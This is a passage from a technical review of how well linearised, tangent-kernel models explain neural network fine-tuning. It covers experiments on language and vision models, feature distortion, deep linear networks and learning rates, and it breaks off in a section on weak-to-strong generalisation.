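The kernel consistently solved AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour on it, so matching accuracy is not enough to establish kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suspect that a very small learning rate could have solved the task linearly, but they chose a larger one because it gave better validation accuracy. The usual way of tuning learning rates can therefore lead away from the lazy regime even when a good linear solution exists.

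### What a prompt changes

Kernel regression is much more sensitive to the prompt than fine-tuning is. With 16 examples per class and a prompt that asks the model to complete "It was", kernel regression reached 88.3% accuracy on SST-2. When the prompt contained only a blank to fill in, kernel regression fell to 78.3%, while fine-tuning still reached 88.1%. Regression on the network's initial features apparently can't make up for a poor prompt the way fine-tuning can.

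The kernel also did worse when the prompt was replaced with a new output layer that had already been trained on frozen features. Its accuracy on SST-2 was 62.3%, compared with 79.7% for fine-tuning.

The exception was TREC, where the kernel did slightly better with a new output layer (58.7%) than with the prompt (56.0%), perhaps because the prompt was little more than a colon. So to help, a prompt has to contain information about the task, not just avoid the need for a new layer.

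### Does a penalty make fine-tuning more linear?

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty from the previous section on the same model, this time with LoRA and the AdamW optimiser. They varied the penalty's strength on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. In the table, "distance" is the length of the displacement, and "gap" is how far apart the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models are.

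| Penalty | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

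A stronger penalty always shortens the displacement, but it doesn't always reduce the gap. On CoLA, the gap is larger at a penalty of 5 than at 0.1. On SST-2, adding a penalty of 0.1 increases the gap by more than a fifth, and only penalties of 5 or more bring it below its unpenalized value.

The gap also shrinks surprisingly little. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 makes the displacement 87% shorter but the gap only 17% smaller. If the gap came mainly from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, and the displacement kept its direction, the gap would have shrunk by about 98%. The linearised model has its own weights in this comparison, so part of the gap may come from the two models ending up with different weights.

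A smaller gap is also ambiguous, because a very strong penalty would close it by keeping both models at their pretrained outputs. A test of linearity would divide the gap by how much fine-tuning changed the outputs. At a penalty of 50, accuracy was lower on both tasks, which suggests that the model had learned less.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which measures how much their probabilities differ. On SST-2 it fell from 0.54 without a penalty to 0.43 with a penalty of 10, so the penalty improved the approximation but did not make it close. If these are averages per example in natural-logarithm units, 0.43 is about the divergence when one model is 93% sure of an answer and the other is undecided.

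The title *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* therefore claims more than this experiment supports. An abstract on the same method, *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization*, makes a weaker claim and describes ordinary fine-tuning as "not always well captured" by the linear approximation.

### Predicting performance from 32 examples

Even a rough linear model could be useful if it predicted which fine-tuning runs would go well. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed K for 32 random training examples before fine-tuning and calculated its regularised condition number,

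(λ_max + σ)/(λ_min + σ), with σ = 10⁻⁴.

The researchers expected lower values to go with better performance. Computing K took 63 seconds on SST-2, while fine-tuning took 794 seconds. On Yelp, a much larger set of reviews, computing K took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

The table gives results for two choices of which weights to tune. Keys, queries and values are weight matrices inside the model's attention layers.

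| Task | Condition number, keys in three layers | Accuracy | Condition number, queries and values in two layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.25% | 9,490 | 73.15% |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.60% | 6,413 | 82.79% |
| Yelp | 39 | 88.23% | 4,167 | 88.24% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 9.6 | 89.49% | 5,899 | 89.50% |

With the keys, the condition number ranks the four tasks perfectly. With the queries and values, it orders Yelp and IMDb incorrectly for accuracy but correctly for loss. Four tasks are too few to establish a general relationship, especially as they differ in many other ways that affect accuracy, such as class balance.

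Within a single task, the condition number predicts accuracy much less well. On IMDb, it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 depending on which weights were tuned, but accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. On Yelp, the choice with the highest condition number was slightly more accurate than the others. SST-2 was the only task where the accuracies of the four choices followed the predicted order.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues respond that σ should change with the type and number of trainable weights, so comparing condition numbers is fair only when both stay the same. That would rule out using a fixed σ to decide, for example, whether to tune keys or queries.

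Results on two other small language models were mixed. On GPT-2, the condition number ranked three tasks correctly, but two of its values were 35 and 36. For RoBERTa, redrawing the 32 examples moved the condition number between 26 and 37, so a difference of 1 could easily be chance. On OPT-125M, Yelp had a higher condition number than IMDb (310 against 210) but also a much higher accuracy (82.1% against 70.0%).

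It is also unclear why the linear model should predict this relationship. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so the condition number depended mostly on the largest, λ_max. In the linear model, a larger λ_max makes one pattern faster to fit and slows the others only if it forces a smaller step size. The condition number may instead reflect some other difference between the tasks, such as text length.

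### Linearised vision models

Researchers in computer vision have mostly asked instead how well a linear model can do when they deliberately train one. Malladi and colleagues cite Mu et al., Maddox et al. and Achille et al. as evidence that gradient features can work well on new image tasks.

Achille and colleagues compared several such methods on ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Training only the last layer gave a median test error 71% higher than ordinary fine-tuning. The method of Mu and colleagues, which linearises the network without other changes, reduced the excess to 47%. Linear quadratic fine-tuning (LQF), Achille and colleagues' own method, reduced it to 12%. If ordinary fine-tuning misclassified 10% of images, the three methods would misclassify 17.1%, 14.7% and 11.2%.

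The improvement came from three changes to training, each of which addresses a weakness of linearised networks:

- Squared error replaces cross-entropy. The product φ(x)·w adds up tens of millions of terms and can become very large. With cross-entropy, the predicted probabilities then get stuck near 0 or 1, and only the last-layer features train effectively.
- Leaky ReLU replaces ReLU. A ReLU unit with a negative input has a gradient of zero. In an ordinary network it can become active again later, but in a linearised one its features for that input stay at zero. A leaky ReLU gives negative inputs a small slope instead.
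- A preconditioner rescales the gradient so that directions with low curvature train faster.

Going back to cross-entropy caused the largest loss of accuracy. The preconditioner changes the speed of training but not the solution, because Achille and colleagues also penalise displacement, which leaves only one minimiser. Without that penalty, the preconditioner could break the minimum-norm result by moving updates out of the row space.

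They explain the need for a preconditioner with a measurement on an ordinary network. The condition number of its loss curvature fell from about 1,482 to 180 during fine-tuning, so training became easier as it went on. This doesn't happen in a linear model trained on squared error, because its curvature is constant. The drop may be a sign of changing features, but it isn't proof, because their ordinary fine-tuning used cross-entropy, whose curvature changes with the predicted probabilities even when the features are fixed.

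LQF did better than ordinary fine-tuning when data were scarce. It also worked with the same learning rate on almost every task, and its closed form gives an estimate of how removing one training image would change a prediction. These results are good reasons to use a linear model, but they aren't evidence that ordinary fine-tuning behaves like one, because the two methods differed in their loss, activation function and optimiser.

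### Adding and subtracting tasks

Task arithmetic gives another reason to make fine-tuning linear. Suppose separate runs on tasks A and B produce displacements w_A and w_B. Adding both to the pretrained weights should give a model that can do both tasks, and subtracting one should remove a skill. In the linearised model, the combined change in output is simply

φ(x)·w_A + φ(x)·w_B.

For the tasks not to interfere, the second term must be zero on A's inputs and the first must be zero on B's. Since w_B is a linear combination of the feature vectors of B's training examples, it doesn't change the output on A's inputs if those vectors are orthogonal to the feature vectors of A's inputs.

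In the running example, task A gives w_A = (2, −1, 1). Let task B have one input with features (1, 1, −1) and target residual 3. Then w_B = (1, 1, −1), and the sum, (3, 0, 0), fits both tasks. If B's input instead has features (0, 1, 0) and target residual 1, then w_B = (0, 1, 0) and the sum is (2, 0, 1). Linearity lets us predict the resulting interference, but A's second output is still too high by 1 and B's output is too low by 1.

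In a real network, curvature adds a term of about w_Aᵀ H(x) w_B, which neither task's run reveals on its own. Four forward passes are enough to measure it:

f(x; θ₀ + w_A + w_B) − f(x; θ₀ + w_A) − f(x; θ₀ + w_B) + f(x; θ₀).

For an exactly linear model, this is zero on every input.

*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* describes linearisation as central to task arithmetic because it separates tasks better and makes their combinations more predictable. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues cite work by Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) on task arithmetic in tangent space, which found that linearised models outperformed non-linear ones. This counts against the idea that ordinary fine-tuning is already linear, since linearising the model would then make no difference.

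### Larger language models

The same tests require much more computation on large generative models. Each gradient of a model with eight billion weights has eight billion entries, and the model has a separate output for every item in its vocabulary. Recent measurements therefore use shortcuts.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial texts, and tracked the kernel K during training. The kernel's magnitude changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. This measure treats each matrix as one vector and ignores overall scale.

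Cosine similarity can stay high even when K changes in ways that matter for training, because it depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. Suppose K has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and the second grows to 10 while the eigenvectors stay the same. The cosine similarity between the old and new K is still 0.996, but gradient descent now fits the part of the targets along the second eigenvector ten times as fast.

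Wang and colleagues prove that a nearly constant direction makes training similar to training with a fixed kernel. But at a similarity of 0.99, their bound allows an error of up to 14% of the size of the whole kernel. An error that size can be far larger than the kernel's small eigenvalues.

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* measured kernels that describe single token positions, in models from RoBERTa-base to LLaMA-3-8B, and found that the sum of the eigenvalues was only 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues of full tangent kernels are as uneven, a few of them could determine most of the cosine similarity.

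Wang and colleagues reduce the computation needed to choose training data with the kernel by taking the gradient of the sum of all outputs instead of one gradient per output. This adds a cross term for every pair of different outputs. They found that the gradients for different outputs were almost orthogonal, with similarities below 0.02. But there are far more cross terms than terms in the exact kernel, so with gradients of equal length and more than about 50 outputs, cross terms of that size could together outweigh the exact kernel unless positive and negative ones cancel.

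Wang and colleagues still found the approximate kernel useful for choosing general training examples to add to 1,000 examples from a specialist field, such as medicine or law. Training Llama3-8B-Instruct on the combined set raised average performance by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points for the specialist examples alone. Part of the gain came from having more data, since randomly chosen examples also helped, but the kernel's choices did better than those of existing selection methods. The initial gradients therefore contain information about which data will help, whether or not training stays linear.

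Other studies measure how far the weights move. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* reports that mean drift stayed below 0.011 in every group of weights during fine-tuning of LLaMA-3-8B. The paper takes this as confirmation that the linear regime holds, though elsewhere it describes its kernel analysis as a guide to design, not an exact description of fine-tuning. A small displacement helps the linear approximation, but its accuracy also depends on curvature, which drift does not measure. In the penalty experiment on SST-2, the output gap was smaller at a distance of 2.52 than at 0.52, so moving the weights less does not guarantee a better approximation.

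A more direct test is to measure the error of the first-order expansion. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports errors of 0.0076 for DeepSeek-LLM-7B and 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2. On a reasoning task about coin flips, both models had errors of about 0.007. The paper calls these errors negligible, but whether they are depends on how much the outputs changed. If the outputs changed by only 0.02, for example, an error of 0.018 would be large.

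The accuracy of the linear approximation also depends on the distance from the pretrained weights. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) measures the approximation error on six language models at distances between 0.05% and 0.25% of the length of the pretrained weight vector. Varying the distance is a good way to find where the approximation fails, but measurements over this range don't show whether it holds for longer runs.

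*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested the linear model to the point of failure, but only for single updates. For each of 100 factual statements, the experiment moved the weights of one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct along the gradient of the correct answer's score. If the gradient is g and the step has length η, the linear model predicts that the score will rise by η‖g‖. This prediction was accurate for steps up to 0.01 but failed for very large ones. But fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradient can change between them even if each step is nearly linear.

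None of these measurements compares a fully fine-tuned large language model with its linearisation, trained from the same weights on the same data. Chen and colleagues came closer in the Qwen2.5-7B experiment described earlier, but they trained only a single added vector, not the model's weights.

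## How does fine-tuning depart from the linear model when features change?

When a large network fails the tests in the previous section, the reason may be unclear. Smaller networks whose weights multiply one another are simple enough to solve on paper, and they show how feature change alters the solution.

### How a new output layer distorts the features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, study the network

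f(x) = v·Bx.

The matrix B turns the input into a few features, and v is the output layer. Pretraining supplies B, while v starts at zero or at random. We then choose whether to train both or only v.

Under squared error, a gradient step adds to B a multiple of

v(e₁x₁ + … + eₙxₙ)ᵀ,

where eⱼ is the training residual on example xⱼ. This matrix sends any input orthogonal to all the training inputs to zero. The features of such an input therefore never change, while those of the training inputs do. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. It does damage because v adapts to the features that have moved, and the network then applies the same v to features that have not.

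In an example with two input coordinates and a single feature, pretraining has found B = (1, 1) and the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂). The feature is perfect, so the model only needs to learn v = 2. The only training input is (1, 0), with label 2. Training v alone gives v = 2, which is correct for every input. If B trains too and v starts at zero, gradient descent with very small steps keeps B₁² − v² constant and ends near B = (1.60, 1) and v = 1.25. The training output is correct, but the output at (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2.

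The linearised model would not have made this mistake. With v at zero, its tangent features are just the last-layer features, so it moves only v. From other starting points, it makes part of the mistake itself:

| Initial v | Output at (0, 1), linearised model | Output at (0, 1), network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| 2 (already fitted) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With v = 1, most of the error already appears in the linear model, because it splits the correction between v and B. A loss of accuracy away from the training data therefore doesn't prove that the linear model has failed. With v = 0, the whole error comes from feature change. The network also doesn't reach its own nearest interpolant, which is slightly closer to the start (1.37, against 1.39 for the solution the network finds) and gives 1.14 at (0, 1).

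Kumar and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that stopping early cannot fix this. They assume nearly perfect pretrained features and test inputs that also vary outside the span of the training inputs. Outputs outside that span are wrong while v is far from its correct value, and if v gets close, the features of the training inputs have by then changed so much that those outputs are still wrong. The test error therefore stays above a fixed bound throughout training.

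When the pretrained features are imperfect, training v alone can't fit the training data, but full fine-tuning can. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in this case, full fine-tuning has lower error than training v alone on new inputs from the training distribution.

### Ten benchmarks

They looked for this trade-off on ten image benchmarks where the test images differ from the training images. In one, the networks learned to classify satellite images of North America and then had to classify images of Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were:

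| Layers trained | Same distribution as training | Shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On average, full fine-tuning gained two points on familiar images and lost seven on shifted ones. Most of the loss comes from three benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 24 points on DomainNet, where the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, and by 18 points on each of two ImageNet variants. The loss averaged about one point on the other seven benchmarks. Full fine-tuning was also worse on new sketches in DomainNet, so distribution shift may not explain all of the gap there.

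Full fine-tuning did better than training only the output layer on the two benchmarks designed to closely resemble the training data, by almost ten points on CIFAR-10.1. It could also do better on shifted data when the pretrained features were lower quality.

Early stopping did not close the gap, as the theorem predicts. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the stopping time and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone.

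The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On a benchmark of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but only by about 13%, whereas in the theory the features of orthogonal inputs don't move at all.

### Why it helps to fit the output layer first

Fitting v before training the other layers leaves smaller residuals, so the features move less. In the example, v = 2 leaves no residual. Kumar and colleagues prove that this procedure gives zero error on shifted data when the pretrained features are perfect, but they don't prove this for imperfect features. In the experiment with animal photographs, the procedure reduced feature movement to about 0.001.

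Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, find a second reason, which is the size of the output layer. They split the tangent kernel into the two blocks from the first section. For a classifier with output matrix V and activations h(x), the kernel is

[h(x)·h(x′) + 1]I + VJ(x)J(x′)ᵀVᵀ.

The first term comes from the output weights and biases, and the second from the inner weights, through the matrix of derivatives J(x). A gradient step changes the activations at x by

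η[J(x)J(x₁)ᵀVᵀe₁ + … + J(x)J(xₙ)ᵀVᵀeₙ],

where each eᵢ is now the correct label minus the predicted probabilities, one entry per class.

The output weights V appear once in the change to the activations but twice in the resulting change to the output, so a larger V lets the network correct its output with less feature change. For example, to raise the output by 3, an activation with an output weight of 1 must increase by 3, while one with a weight of 30 only has to increase by 0.1.

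Training the output layer alone makes V large because cross-entropy rewards ever larger outputs on separable data. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, it raised the norm of V in RoBERTa from 0.78 to 31. Full fine-tuning then moved the features by 4.7, compared with 21.6 when it started from a new output layer. Tomihari and Sato also rescaled V directly before full fine-tuning and found that larger values almost always meant less feature change, so better starting predictions are not the only reason the features move less.

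But V also multiplies any remaining change in the features, so even small changes can cause large changes in the outputs. A large V makes predictions overconfident too. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy on RTE was 64 percentage points with the two-stage method and 53 with ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points.

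The analysis treats fine-tuning as a single pass with a fixed kernel. It can explain why the features start to move more slowly, but not where they end up after long training.

### How depth changes the solution

A deep linear network computes f(x) = x·β, where β is a product of L weight matrices, W₁W₂…W_L. The function is linear in its input but not in its parameters. For a source task θ_S and a target task θ_T, Shachaf and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.2 that fine-tuning ends at

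β = ρP_null θ_S + P_row θ_T, with ρ = (‖β‖/‖θ_S‖)^((L−1)/L).

With one layer, ρ = 1, which gives the earlier result for linear regression. With more layers, training rescales the part of the source task that the data do not constrain.

The gradient of W₁ still lies in the row space of the training inputs, so the null-space part of W₁ never changes. But the later layers multiply that part, and these layers grow if the target task requires larger outputs. The theorem assumes the weights were balanced before pretraining, meaning WⱼᵀWⱼ = Wⱼ₊₁Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ for neighbouring layers. This is nearly true if the weights start close to zero. Balance keeps all the layers the same size, which determines ρ. As the number of layers grows, ρ tends to ‖P_row θ_T‖/‖P_row θ_S‖.

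Suppose the pretrained function is x₁ + x₂, the target is a(x₁ + x₂), and the only training input is (1, 0). The correct output at (0, 1) is a, but a one-layer model leaves it at 1. Deeper networks come closer:

| Layers | Network, a = 2 | Linearised network, a = 2 | Network, a = 10 | Linearised network, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 2.71 | 4.00 |
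| 3 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 3.86 | 5.50 |
| Infinitely many | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

For a = 2, the linearised network is accurate to within 0.05, so most of the effect of depth comes from the tangent features. With two or more layers, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have overlapping features even though the inputs are orthogonal. At two or three layers, feature change makes a large difference only for a = 10, where the weights have to move much further.

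Rescaling helps if the target is a scaled copy of the source. In that case, Shachaf and colleagues prove that an infinitely deep network needs only one training example. If the tasks differ in other ways, rescaling hurts. If the target in the example were 2x₁ + x₂, the one-layer model would learn it exactly, while an infinitely deep network would wrongly double the second coefficient.

Whether freezing the first layer is safe depends on what the pretrained features can represent. Here, as in Tahir and colleagues' networks, they can represent only multiples of the source task, so freezing them prevents the network from learning anything else. Freezing has the opposite effect in Kumar and colleagues' model because the frozen features contain everything the target needs.

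### Starting from zero and missing the minimum norm

Most of the networks discussed so far started from a non-zero function or had a kernel that depended on the new output layer. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study a network whose output starts at exactly zero but which still does not find the minimum-norm solution, in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*.

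In their diagonal linear network, each input coordinate has its own coefficient,

β = w⁺v⁺ − w⁻v⁻,

where the w's are first-layer weights and the v's are output weights. If the two products are equal, β is zero even though the weights are not. After pretraining, Anguita and colleagues set both w's to the sum of their pretrained values and both v's to a chosen number γ. Fine-tuning therefore starts from the zero function, but with weights that still depend on pretraining.

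Let s = w² + γ² be the size of a coordinate's starting weights. With infinitely small steps, fine-tuning reaches the interpolant with the smallest total penalty, where a coefficient β costs

q(β) = (s/2)[1 − √(1 + β²/s²) + (β/s)·arcsinh(β/s)].

This replaces squared length, and it has two limits:

- If |β| is much smaller than s, the penalty is about β²/(4s), a weighted squared length.
- If |β| is much larger than s, it is about ½|β|(ln(2|β|/s) − 1), which is nearly proportional to |β|.

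The second limit arises because each weight's gradient is proportional to its partner. Coordinates therefore grow faster as they get larger, so training tends to put a lot of weight on a few of them. If the weights start large, they change little relative to their size, and this feedback stays weak.

The running example has training inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels 3 and 0. If every coordinate has the same s, the network learns:

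| Starting size s | Fine-tuned coefficients |
|---|---|
| 10 | (2.00, −1.00, 1.00) |
| 1 | (2.17, −0.83, 0.83) |
| 0.1 | (2.64, −0.36, 0.36) |
| 0.01 | (2.88, −0.12, 0.12) |

Every run starts from the zero function and fits the data exactly. The linearised network would give (2, −1, 1) every time, but only the first run comes close to that. As s shrinks, the solution approaches (3, 0, 0), the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute values. The minimum-norm result therefore requires both a zero starting function and starting weights that are large compared with the coefficients to be learned.

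### Four regimes

Pretraining affects the result through s. If b is a coordinate's pretrained coefficient, then

s = (1 + τ)(c + √(c² + b²)) + γ².

Here c is the value of w² + v² before pretraining, and τ measures the balance between the layers, from 1 if all the initial weight is in the first layer to −1 if it is all in the output layer. (The theorem in the main text halves the γ² term, but the derivation in the appendix gives the form used here.) Coordinates that pretraining used have a larger s, so fine-tuning penalizes their use less.

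With c = 0.001 and γ = 0, the running example becomes:

| Pretrained coefficients | Balance τ | Fine-tuned network | Linearised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (2.95, −0.05, 0.05) | (2, −1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 3) | 0 | (1.79, −1.21, 1.21) | (1.50, −1.50, 1.50) |
| (0, 0, 3) | −0.99 | (2.80, −0.20, 0.20) | (1.50, −1.50, 1.50) |

Pretraining on the third coordinate makes fine-tuning rely on it much more. Changing the balance between the layers can almost completely undo this, even though the linearised solution stays the same.

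Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Approximate penalty | How to reach it | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, ignores pretraining | Sum of β² | Large c or γ | None of the three task types they compare |
| Lazy, uses pretraining | Sum of β²/\|b\| | Small c, τ near 1 | Tasks that need the same features |
| Feature-learning, ignores pretraining | Sum of \|β\| | γ near zero, τ near −1 | Tasks that need a few new features |
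| Feature-learning, uses pretraining | Between the previous two | Small c and γ, intermediate τ | Tasks that need a few of the pretrained features |

A network can't have the full benefits of both pretraining and sparsity. Anguita and colleagues describe the penalty with two numbers: its order, which is 1 for absolute values and 2 for squares, and its dependence on the pretrained coefficient, which ranges from 0 to −1. They prove that the sum of the two is always between 1 and 2. Full dependence on pretraining (−1) therefore requires a quadratic penalty, which doesn't favor sparse solutions.

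Experiments on ResNet-18, an image network, tested the theory. The network was pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, for each of 50 random splits. Fine-tuning generalised better when the early layers had smaller initial weights, and worse when all the layers had larger ones. Shrinking the output layer after pretraining helped for intermediate amounts of data. In each case, the fine-tuned activations in the last stage of the network occupied fewer dimensions than before, and most of those dimensions came from pretraining, as the theory predicts for the fourth regime.

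The first two changes also affect pretraining, so they might help by producing better features rather than by changing how fine-tuning uses them. Only the change to the output layer isolates the effect on fine-tuning. The differences between individual settings of the early layers were not always consistent or statistically significant.

Smaller early weights still helped when Anguita and colleagues fine-tuned on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, or used the Adam optimiser. Such weights also generally helped small Transformers that pretrained on arithmetic with remainders and then fine-tuned on old and new divisors. Divisors that shared no prime factors with the pretraining divisors were noticeably harder. (The fine-tuning task is addition in the paper's text but multiplication in a figure caption.) None of these experiments controlled the number of features the tasks shared, which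 should determine the best regime.

### Large steps

In the linear model, every step size that converges leads to the same solution, and larger steps diverge. A real network can also recover from a step size that is too large by changing its features. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) describes three ranges of step size for a network trained on squared error. Training converges steadily for steps up to 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian at the start, and diverges above 4/λ₀. Between these limits, the loss first rises while the curvature falls, until the step size becomes stable. Infinitely wide networks lack this middle range.

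A network with two weights, f = uv, can converge at a learning rate where its linear model diverges. Let the weights start at u = 0.1 and v = 2, and let the correct output be 0. The kernel, u² + v², starts at 4.01. With learning rate η = 0.7, the linear model multiplies its error by about −1.8 at every step and diverges. The network's error also grows at first, from 0.2 to 0.97 after four steps. But the larger error shrinks v, the kernel falls to about 0.9, and training converges.

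The learning rate also seems to affect which solution language models reach. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, on conversations. At the same training loss, higher learning rates led to lower scores on six tests of general ability and rotated the activations further from those of the pretrained model. They measured this rotation by the average principal angle between the main directions of the two sets of activations.

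Early in training, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but the reduction in loss grew less than proportionally. Several small steps could therefore lower the loss as much as one large step, with less rotation. The rotation is more direct evidence that the features changed than lost abilities are. Lost abilities alone would not show this, because with optimisers such as Adam, the step size can affect the solution even if the features are fixed.

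Rofin and colleagues found the same pattern in a diagonal linear network that started from pretrained weights. Both large and small steps fitted the new data, but large steps removed features useful only for the old task, while small steps mostly kept them. They explain this with a 2023 result by Even and colleagues, that large steps in stochastic gradient descent have a similar effect to smaller starting weights. Large steps reduce s in the penalty above and so favour sparse solutions.

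These comparisons use training loss and do not show whether the model also learned the new task better with the larger steps. A practitioner might accept some forgetting for better performance on new conversations.

### Long training and unfamiliar tasks

The rotation also grew during fine-tuning, so a run that starts close to the linear model can drift away from it. Long pretraining can make this worse. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with more pretraining sometimes forget more during fine-tuning, which they called catastrophic overtraining. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Smaller steps let the network settle in regions of higher curvature, where a given fine-tuning step has a larger effect.

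Their clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. Its curvature and how much its features drifted during fine-tuning stayed about the same for most of pretraining, then both rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall. They estimated curvature by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

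Last-layer features may help less when a new task differs more from pretraining. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained linear classifiers on activations from different depths of vision transformers. Classifiers on the final layers did worse as the new images became less like the pretraining images, while those on intermediate layers held up better. A linear model that uses only last-layer features could therefore fail on a task even when intermediate layers contain useful information.

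Pretraining can also specialise the features too much. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) finds that extremely strong feature learning in a two-layer network can leave a kernel with a single direction, which undermines later fine-tuning. The frozen first layer in the deep linear network has the same problem.

### When changing the features helps

If the pretrained features cannot express the new task, fine-tuning has to change them. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a target that is the sum of m + 1 ReLU units. Pretraining has learned m of them, and fine-tuning has to find the last one without damaging the others.

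The proposed solution is to train the output layer much faster than the hidden layer. In the theory, the output weights are always optimal for the current features. A spare hidden unit starts with tiny weights and learns the missing feature. A unit's direction turns at a rate inversely proportional to the squared length of its weight vector, so the spare unit turns towards the missing feature while the others hardly move.

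Fine-tuning requires a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, regardless of how many features the network already has. Learning all m features from scratch would require at least on the order of md examples. The proof assumes that the features are orthogonal, that d is at least of order m², and that only one unit is missing.

Fitting the output layer first is not enough to prevent feature distortion when the pretrained model lacks a feature the task needs. The best output weights for the other features partly compensate for the missing one, so they have to change again once it appears. Ordinary fine-tuning distorts the old features while these weights change.

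In a simulation with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, fitting the output layer first gave good results for a while, but then the test error rose. By the end, the old features were about as distorted as after ordinary fine-tuning. The two-speed method preserved them and had a much lower test error. Penalising the displacement of the hidden weights worked about as well, but penalising the displacement of all the weights was much worse. Both successful methods needed many more passes through the data.

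Every method except training the output layer alone reached nearly zero training loss, so the differences came from which solution each found. The best methods kept the old features nearly fixed and let the network learn the missing feature.

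## What does the linear model say about training on another model's outputs?

So far the training labels have been either correct or randomly wrong. When another model, the teacher, supplies the labels, the errors follow a pattern because they depend on what the teacher has and hasn't learned. The model trained on these labels is called the student.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on a task and used its answers as training labels for a much larger one. They meant this as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) recount in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a GPT-4 student did nearly 20% better than its GPT-2-level teacher on language tasks. This effect, called weak-to-strong generalisation, is puzzling because training pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's answers,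 including the wrong ones.

### Where the teacher's errors go

Let r be the target residual that the true labels would give, and let ε list the teacher's errors on the student's training inputs. The student then has to fit r + ε. The minimum-norm solution is linear in whatever it fits, so the student's output on a new input x is

f(x; θ₀) + k(x)K⁻¹r + k(x)K⁻¹ε,

where k(x) is the row of inner products between the features of x and those of the training inputs. The first two terms are what the student would have predicted after training on the true labels. The last term is the effect of the teacher's errors.

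If x is the i-th training input, k(x) is the i-th row of K, so the last term is exactly εᵢ. The student therefore reproduces every error on the inputs it trains on. On other inputs, this term depends on the features. In the earlier example with 10 strong directions, 100,000 weak ones and 1,000 training examples, the fit behaves like ridge regression on the strong features on new inputs. The last term is then close to what that regression would predict if trained on the errors alone.

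In this example, about 99% of any error pattern that the strong features can express carries over to new inputs, and hardly anything else does. The same mechanism produces benign overfitting, but a teacher's errors can do more damage than random ones because they could lie entirely in the 10 strong directions. Independent random errors have only about 1% of their squared size there.

### From guessing to near-perfect accuracy

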